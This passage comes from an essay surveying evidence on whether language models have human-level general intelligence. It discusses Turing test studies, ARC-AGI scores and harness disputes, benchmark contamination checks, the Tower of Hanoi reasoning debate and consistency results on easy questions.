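A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objects that comparing models with individual people unfairly favors the models. Chen and colleagues don't expect a model to match every specialist, because no person could, but no person has a model's memory, data or energy supply either. The commenter compares this to firing a projectile from a cannon and announcing that humans have achieved flight. The objection matters much more for judging how well a system uses its resources than for judging what it can do.

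Others on the same page claim that language models only interpolate, meaning they fill gaps between training examples and can't extrapolate beyond them. One reply there is that this is hard to test, because text can vary in so many ways at once that nearly every new input lies outside the region the training examples enclose. By the usual mathematical definition, then, the models nearly always extrapolate, so critics need to specify which kind of novelty they mean.

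Some replies reject the yes-or-no question. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes that AI moves along a single line from narrow systems through human-level ones to superintelligence. Duraisamy (2026) supports the *Nature* article but qualifies "general intelligence" as "jagged/operational". These descriptions suit uneven abilities better than a single label does. A system could be broad enough to count as generally intelligent yet too unreliable to replace a person in a job that needs several abilities at once.

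### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online recruitment service. (Benjamin Bergen, who ran the study, and Leon Bergen are different people at the same university.)

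Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator talked to both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes and then judged which one was human. The AI's replies arrived after a delay that imitated reading and typing. A typical game contained only eight messages.

The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 in two conditions. In one, they told the model the basics of the game and instructed it to convince the interrogator that it was human. In the other, they also gave it the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, leaves out periods and usually answers in fewer than five words. The baselines were ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o without the persona. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human, which would be 50% of the time if they guessed at random.

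| AI witness | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than chance in both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real humans. In Jones and Bergen's earlier experiments, interrogators talked to one witness at a time, so they could judge every witness human. GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and 54% in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), while real people passed in about two-thirds. The 2025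 result is stronger evidence because each model was compared directly with a person and had to be chosen as the human.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any more knowledgeable or better at reasoning. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness didn't know something an AI would know. To pass, a model therefore has to hide some of its abilities, so Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct measure of intelligence.

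They also argue that adopting a persona easily is part of what makes a model flexible. This is fair, and it makes the result modest evidence of instructability. But a model trained only for casual chat might also pass, and a very capable system with an unusual style might fail. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people accept that language models have passed but still deny that they are intelligent. This position is consistent, and Chen and colleagues themselves put the test in their lowest tier.

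### Data, creativity and continued learning

Joscha Bach's objection about the amount of data models consume still applies in late 2026, since OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with the same kind of pre-training on vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues' example of two chess masters answers only part of the objection, because the master who learned in a year will probably also learn the next game faster.

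Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. Humans fail that standard by definition, so it can't be a requirement for human-level AGI.

Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Speed alone would be weak evidence of creativity. But few people could have produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof at any speed, though it came from a stronger model than Astra. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down earlier AI proofs partly because some unsolved problems are merely obscure. Navier–Stokes is not obscure, so the proof weakens their argument. The proof may still combine known techniques, as many human proofs do, and one proof doesn't show creativity in art or business.

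Goertzel's other complaint, that current models can't keep learning, has held up better. Astra's scores on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 indicate that it can learn within a session, and a model can save notes for later. But reading notes is different from practicing a skill until it becomes part of the network. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares the models' deficit to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that impairs the formation of new memories, and doubts that it rules out general intelligence. The comparison works if general intelligence is defined by present abilities, but if it is defined by acquiring skills, an inability to retain them is a serious gap.

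### The charge of moving the goalposts

Supporters of the claim that AGI is here often accuse critics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser gives this charge some support, writing that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after each advance, from chess and Go to chatbots. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that some skeptics would accept no evidence because they want to preserve something special about people.

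Critics reply that the early tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without the broad intelligence people had assumed it would need. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept a similar point about professional exams. A person who passes a law exam usually has many related skills that the exam doesn't cover, but a model trained on that type of question may not.

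The date of an objection can help show whether it is a fair correction or an excuse. Jones and Bergen trace the objection that human judges are too easily fooled back to 1964, long before any machine passed a standard Turing test, so critics who raise it now aren't inventing it to avoid the result. A requirement that first appears after a model has met all the others deserves more suspicion. So does a supporter's decision to drop a requirement, such as physical skill or independent goals, once it becomes inconvenient.

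Success on a test is still some evidence of general intelligence, even if researchers later replace the test because it was a bad proxy. Deep Blue and AlphaFold could each do only one kind of task. When one language model holds a conversation, writes programs and solves olympiad problems, a separate narrow solution for each test is a less satisfying explanation, because a single system has to contain them all. That explanation remains possible if the training data covered every test.

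## Tests on unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI series

To rule that explanation out, researchers need tasks that no training data could have covered. In CASP, the contest AlphaFold won, entrants know years in advance that they will have to predict protein structures, and only the answers are hidden. In the ARC-AGI series, the tasks are hidden too. François Chollet released the first version in 2019 to test for intelligence, which he defines as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with Mike Knoop, develops the tests and runs a yearly competition on them.

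### Grid puzzles

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with colored grids, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Each puzzle contains a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which the same rule turns the "before" grid into the "after" grid. The test-taker then gets a new "before" grid and has two attempts to produce the right "after" grid.

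A puzzle might have several gray shapes and one small colored square in each "before" grid. The square is red in the first pair, green in the second and yellow in the third. In each "after" grid, the largest shape is now the color of the square and nothing else has changed. If the new grid has a blue square, most people would color its largest shape blue.

Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the published puzzles should not help much with the hidden ones. The puzzles also assume only Core Knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, numbers and space that children usually acquire before age four. Knowing many facts should therefore give a language model little advantage.

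ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The foundation tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, which requires sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, with some risk of a leak. It keeps the other set fully private for the competition.

The foundation also tests the puzzles on people. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and together solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. ARC-AGI-2 is considerably harder. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about five minutes for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

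### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes several of the games, which have code names so that their titles reveal nothing about them. In one called cd82, one key rotates a container and another applies paint. The player completes a level by turning the container the right way and then painting a copy of a target picture. A new player has to discover all of this by trying things. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

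The designers left letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They also checked for overlap, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so practicing on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

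The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with ten people attempting each one. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. So its report that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. A system that completes every game has probably done better than most people would.

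### Scoring by actions

An AI's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes. This penalizes an AI that tries everything until something works, and it allows a direct comparison with people. The score for each completed level is

level score = (h ÷ a)², with h ÷ a capped at 1.15

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, the median number among people who completed the level.

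Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. An AI that also takes 20 scores 100%. One that takes 40 scores (20 ÷ 40)², or 25%, and one that takes 80 scores about 6%. In official tests, the foundation stops an AI that reaches five times the human baseline, so a solution that needs more actions than that scores 0%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth and add up to 15. If an AI matches the human baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 25%. A second cap prevents an AI from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the early ones. The overall score is the average over all the games.

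The score counts only actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an AI can therefore do any amount of computation between moves without losing points. The score measures how efficiently an AI uses experience, not how efficiently it uses computing power. People are still far cheaper. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, whereas GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games.

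### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for about five years. The winning entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches scored below that level until 2024. Developers made language models vastly larger during those years, but the models still did poorly on the puzzles. In 2024 one team reached 53.5% by training its network further on the examples in each puzzle before answering it.

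That December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a record score for o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. o3-medium, a version OpenAI released later, scored about twice the 30% that ARC Prize gives as the usual ceiling for comparable systems. But on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format and assumes the same basic knowledge, o3 scored only 3% in May 2025. Its skill at the first puzzles evidently didn't extend to ones that required several steps of reasoning.

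AI systems reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, and the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified by December, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. A year later, four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the competition's main prize. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, was among them with 91.25%.

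ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. The table below gives scores under two harnesses, which are the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. The "standard" harness is the same for every company's models, while the "provider adapter" uses memory features designed by the model's developer.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
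| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The dates in the December rows show when Faisal reported the scores, on the 6th, rather than when the models were released. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reported its score as 79% that month. Competition entries have also improved quickly, although they have to run offline on limited hardware. The company Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

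### One model, two scores

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it chose to test models with as little surrounding software, or "harness", as possible, because a harness can contain a great deal of human help. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that harnesses engineered for the benchmark are a poor way to measure progress toward AGI.

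In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness withheld too much from the model, because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves but not its reasons for making them. According to the technology site Noqta, the harness also deleted the oldest part of the conversation once the conversation passed about 175,000 characters. Those early observations may be the most useful ones in a game that a player has to learn by exploring.

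OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which condenses old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol now completed all six levels of the painting game cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

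By the time Astra came out in September, ARC Prize was reporting results from both its standard harness and the provider adapter. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

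| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. That run can't have had much private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game. The adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort, perhaps because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

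*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) bases the claim in its title on these figures. Constantin also points out that many reports, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Her criticism of that comparison is correct and important, but the title goes too far, because Astra did much better than Sol under both sets of conditions. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones.

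There are good reasons to treat the standard score as the measure of the model. Every model faces the same conditions, and outsiders can read everything it carries forward, whereas they cannot inspect a company's hidden reasoning state. Deciding what to write down is also part of learning a new task. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

One argument for the adapter is that the human testers kept their memories between moves. If they had forgotten their reasoning after every turn and had only their own brief notes, they would surely have done worse, but nobody would have concluded that they couldn't learn the games. Another is that developers offer the memory features for all kinds of work, and unlike a harness built for the benchmark, these features contain no advice about puzzles.

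The adapter score better measures whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games, because a general system may reasonably include a memory. The standard score shows a real weakness, since Astra is much less reliable when it has to decide what it will need to remember. The standard score is also now more useful for comparing models, because the best ones all score close to 100% with the adapter. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 is about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

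Some harnesses are harder to classify. One called Schema makes a model write down each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% with two Claude models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), in the summer, when the best official score was still 7.8%. They used the public games, reran any game that scored below 80 using the stronger model, and kept the better result. Schema contains no solutions to particular games, but it gives the model a method of investigation, so some of the credit for the score belongs to the people who chose that method.

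### How Astra played

A record of how a model plays can show whether it has understood a game. ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. Most often, the models failed because they noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus found out how to rotate the container by its fourth move and saw the paint by its sixth, but it never connected the two. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for games from their training data. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout.

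Opus completed the first level of a game called ka59 based on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The assumption happened to work on that level, but Opus got stuck on the second, where the real rule mattered. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence of understanding until the model also solves harder levels that depend on the real rule.

Astra, by contrast, invented a compact notation for each game and used it in its notes to record rules, positions and plans. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to colored mechanisms that it identified by number. In another, it recorded the turn, its coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize calls such notes a compact symbolic model of the game. They are good evidence that Astra was following rules it had worked out and not just pressing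 keys until something happened, although a model's notes may leave out some of what determines its moves.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. With that average reduction, it would finish a level in about 19 actions where the median person needed 40. The scoring rule caps the credit for using fewer actions, so finishing in 19 would earn no more than finishing in about 35, and a score near 100% understates Astra's efficiency.

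This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could complete the games. It now finds that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the human testers. They had 90 minutes and earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved, so they had good reason to finish quickly but no financial reason to save actions. Astra could think longer before each move without losing points.

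### What success can confirm

In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this criterion, one clear example of such a task is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. ARC-AGI-3 launched with 135 examples, when models could already solve many of the earlier puzzles. Passing tests is less conclusive, because a system that passes any number of them might still fail one that nobody has written yet.

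Failing ARC-AGI-3 can be stronger evidence against generality than passing is for it, as an illustrative calculation with the likelihood ratio shows. Suppose we are 50% confident that a system is general. A general system would pass with probability 0.95, and a specialist trained on many similar games would pass with probability 0.5. A pass would then raise our confidence to about 66%, while a failure would lower it to about 9%. The strength of a pass as evidence depends heavily on how well a specialist could do. If the specialist had only a 0.1 chance of passing, a pass would raise our confidence to about 90%.

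Specialized systems have done fairly well on the grid puzzles. Chollet and Knoop's report describes a network with 7 million adjustable settings, far too small to be a useful language model, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By late 2026, a network with 76 million settings, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. These systems can't hold a conversation or write an essay, so a moderate score on the puzzles is weak evidence of generality.

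Specialized systems have been less successful at the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. In a 2025 preview competition, a small network that learned which actions changed the picture won with a score of 12.58%, mostly by exploring as much as it could. The leading entries in 2026 used general language models. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which led the competition in June, found that hand-made tools hurt its model's performance and credited its gains largely to better base models. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better evidence of generality than success on the earlier versions.

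Specialized engineering still helps. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open language model. The entry wasn't trained on the test games, and it learned each one by keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. But Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, some made specifically for the competition.

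A company could also train a model on huge numbers of similar tasks. The foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This doesn't show that the model knew the hidden answers, but it does show that the model was familiar with the format, which makes the puzzles less novel than their designers intended. To reduce this problem, the foundation made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, but it can't hide the format, which developers have known since March.

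A failed test can also be misleading. Sol's poor results on cd82 looked like an inability to learn the game, until OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and it completed every level. Suppose a harness is so restrictive that a general system would fail half the time, and other systems would fail 90% of the time. A failure would lower our confidence that a system is general only from 50% to about 36%. Researchers have to show that the conditions were fair before a failure can refute a claim of generality.

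The designers also look for tasks that current AI can't do, so a low score at launch partly reflects how they chose the tasks. A score below 1% shows that people can do some tasks that models can't, but not how common those tasks are. Likewise, a later rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months doesn't mean that AI went from almost no general ability to nearly all of it.

Replacing each beaten version doesn't change the standard, because the criterion Chollet stated in advance requires designers to keep looking for new gaps. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how hard they must look before giving up. The search is already getting more expensive, since ARC-AGI-3 required its own game studio and hundreds of candidate games. Each version has also lasted less time than the one before, which is some evidence of progress.

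ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, may not fit the criterion. Faisal reports that it will test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. If ordinary people can't do those tasks either, a model's failure won't be evidence that it lacks human-level generality, although success would be impressive. To keep the test consistent with the rest of the series, the foundation will have to find invention problems that most people can solve.

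ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The games are also short; people who succeeded took a median of about eight minutes. Astra has shown that it can learn a small, unfamiliar world in one session with very little experience, but the games don't test whether it could learn an unfamiliar job over several months and retain what it learned.

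## Checks on benchmark success: contamination, altered questions and validity

ARC-AGI uses hidden tasks so that models can't prepare for them, but most benchmarks use fixed questions that anyone can download. A high score on such a benchmark can mislead in three ways. The model's training data may have included the answers. The model may succeed only when questions take their usual form. Or the test may measure something other than the ability in its title, as a history exam would if most of the marks were for writing speed.

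### Answers in the training data

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for test questions, but most developers keep theirs secret. Researchers therefore look for clues in the model's behavior. The model may assign unusually high probabilities to the exact wording of a test question, complete a question from its first half, or do worse on newly written questions of the same type. High probabilities are often a weak clue. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which text from a model's training data was hard to distinguish from other text.

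*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more direct test on four base models, which have had only pre-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the official answer, and none of this was in the prompt.

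ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval along with their official solutions, and copied the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting the answer to every leaked question as wrong.

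| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjusted score understates ERNIE's ability, because it could probably solve some of the leaked problems unaided. But the test misses any question that a model has seen and would reproduce only in different words. Hy3 and DeepSeek lose less than two points each, so a base model can score well without much leaked material. Nobody outside the companies can run this test on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because their base versions are not public.

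Models can also learn test content after pre-training. Terminal-Bench sets computer tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, the output of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, included requirements that appear only in those hidden tests. This happened on one task with the earlier Kimi K3. For a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A musician might guess typical ranges, so this example is not conclusive. These results come from a repeat of an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, whose own finding is harder to attribute to guessing. After they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the rule.

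### Familiar questions with small changes

A model that has only memorized a question should do worse when the question is changed slightly. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested this by turning GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. The models it tested did worse when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis were rather small, reduced accuracy by as much as 65%.

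Those models are long out of date, but altered questions still lower the scores of newer ones. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. One change requires lowercase filenames. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

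These drops suggest that both models depend partly on having seen the original tasks or similar ones. The altered tasks might also be harder for anyone, which researchers could check by giving both versions to programmers. Both models kept about four-fifths of their original scores, so they can often adapt a solution when the requirements change.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Another way to tell a general method from a memorized answer is to make a problem longer without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and can't place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In the other puzzles, the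 player swaps two sets of checkers, rearranges stacks of blocks, or takes pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left together.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models trained to reason at length, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A simulator checked every move. On each puzzle, accuracy declined as the puzzle grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks but began to fail at about eight. Near the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

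*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the failures on the design of the experiment. At about 10 tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks. One model stopped early, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues had also counted failures on river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

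Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers of more than 12 disks. But the models had already failed at much smaller sizes, as Lawsen acknowledged. With eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 of 255, and most failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. Lawsen's programs are also weak evidence of reasoning, because standard solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are easy to find online.

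A better explanation for many of the failures is that models make small slips that add up over a long task. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave three models a simple algorithm for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and asked for a growing number of moves. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following the formula they had derived for small errors building up in the network's attention mechanism. The same formula fitted most of their other tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying. They also found that labelling each digit with its place value made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at multiplication than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt. A model with no grasp of multiplication would be unlikely to benefit so much from labels.

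Such slips can look like a collapse because their effect compounds over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how many steps models could manage by giving them a list of words, a number for each word and instructions to keep a running total. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in one response, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Models that answered without reasoning first became more error-prone once their own earlier mistakes were in the conversation, but reasoning models did not.

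Failures caused by slips still count. Under a definition of AGI based on what a system can do, a model that understands a procedure but can't carry it out has failed the task. But the limit rises as models improve. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. The average for all six models still fell sharply at the higher levels of difficulty, and nearly all of them failed at Sudoku. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

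### "Humanity's First Exam"

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the latest models reliably answer easy questions, whereas most benchmarks get harder as models improve. Its 544 questions are in 136 groups of four. Each group contains an original question and three variants that require the same skill but differ in details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the picture. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming.

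The Google team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Four people also tried each original question without tools, typically taking about a minute, and the team kept it only if at least three answered correctly.

Each of 18 models then answered every question six times, also without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, on all four of four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries at a group of four questions, with four tries at each. The five best models did as follows.

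| Model | One try | Four out of four, same question | All 16 tries, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The last column averages 86%. To see how 97% can turn into 86%, suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right on every try and its errors are random. Its chance of getting all 16 tries right is 0.97¹⁶, or only 61%. Now suppose instead that it always gets the same 3 questions in every 100 wrong and the rest right, so repeating a question makes no difference. 100 questions make 25 groups of four, and if the three bad questions are in different groups, the model fails 3 of the 25 and scores 88%.

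The real average is much closer to 88% than to 61%, so the best models mostly fail the same questions repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra, the clearest case, answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times, so its results were mixed on only 0.4% of questions. Most of its failed groups came from about a dozen questions that it kept getting wrong. Weaker models are less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

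Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the top 12 solve at least 99% of the groups at least once. That standard is too easy, since a group counts as solved if one answer in 16 is correct, even if the model fails the other three questions every time.

Misread images account for 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. A language model sorted the errors, and a second one put the share at 72%. Extra reasoning helps little with misread images. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-try score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones among all the candidate questions.

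In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a changed condition. AlphaFold 3 made a similar error when it left ATP in a binding site that could no longer hold it. But the top 12 language models were nearly as consistent on the altered questions as on the originals, differing by at most 4.5 percentage points. Leading models therefore handle small changes to easy questions well, but they still struggle to perceive images consistently.

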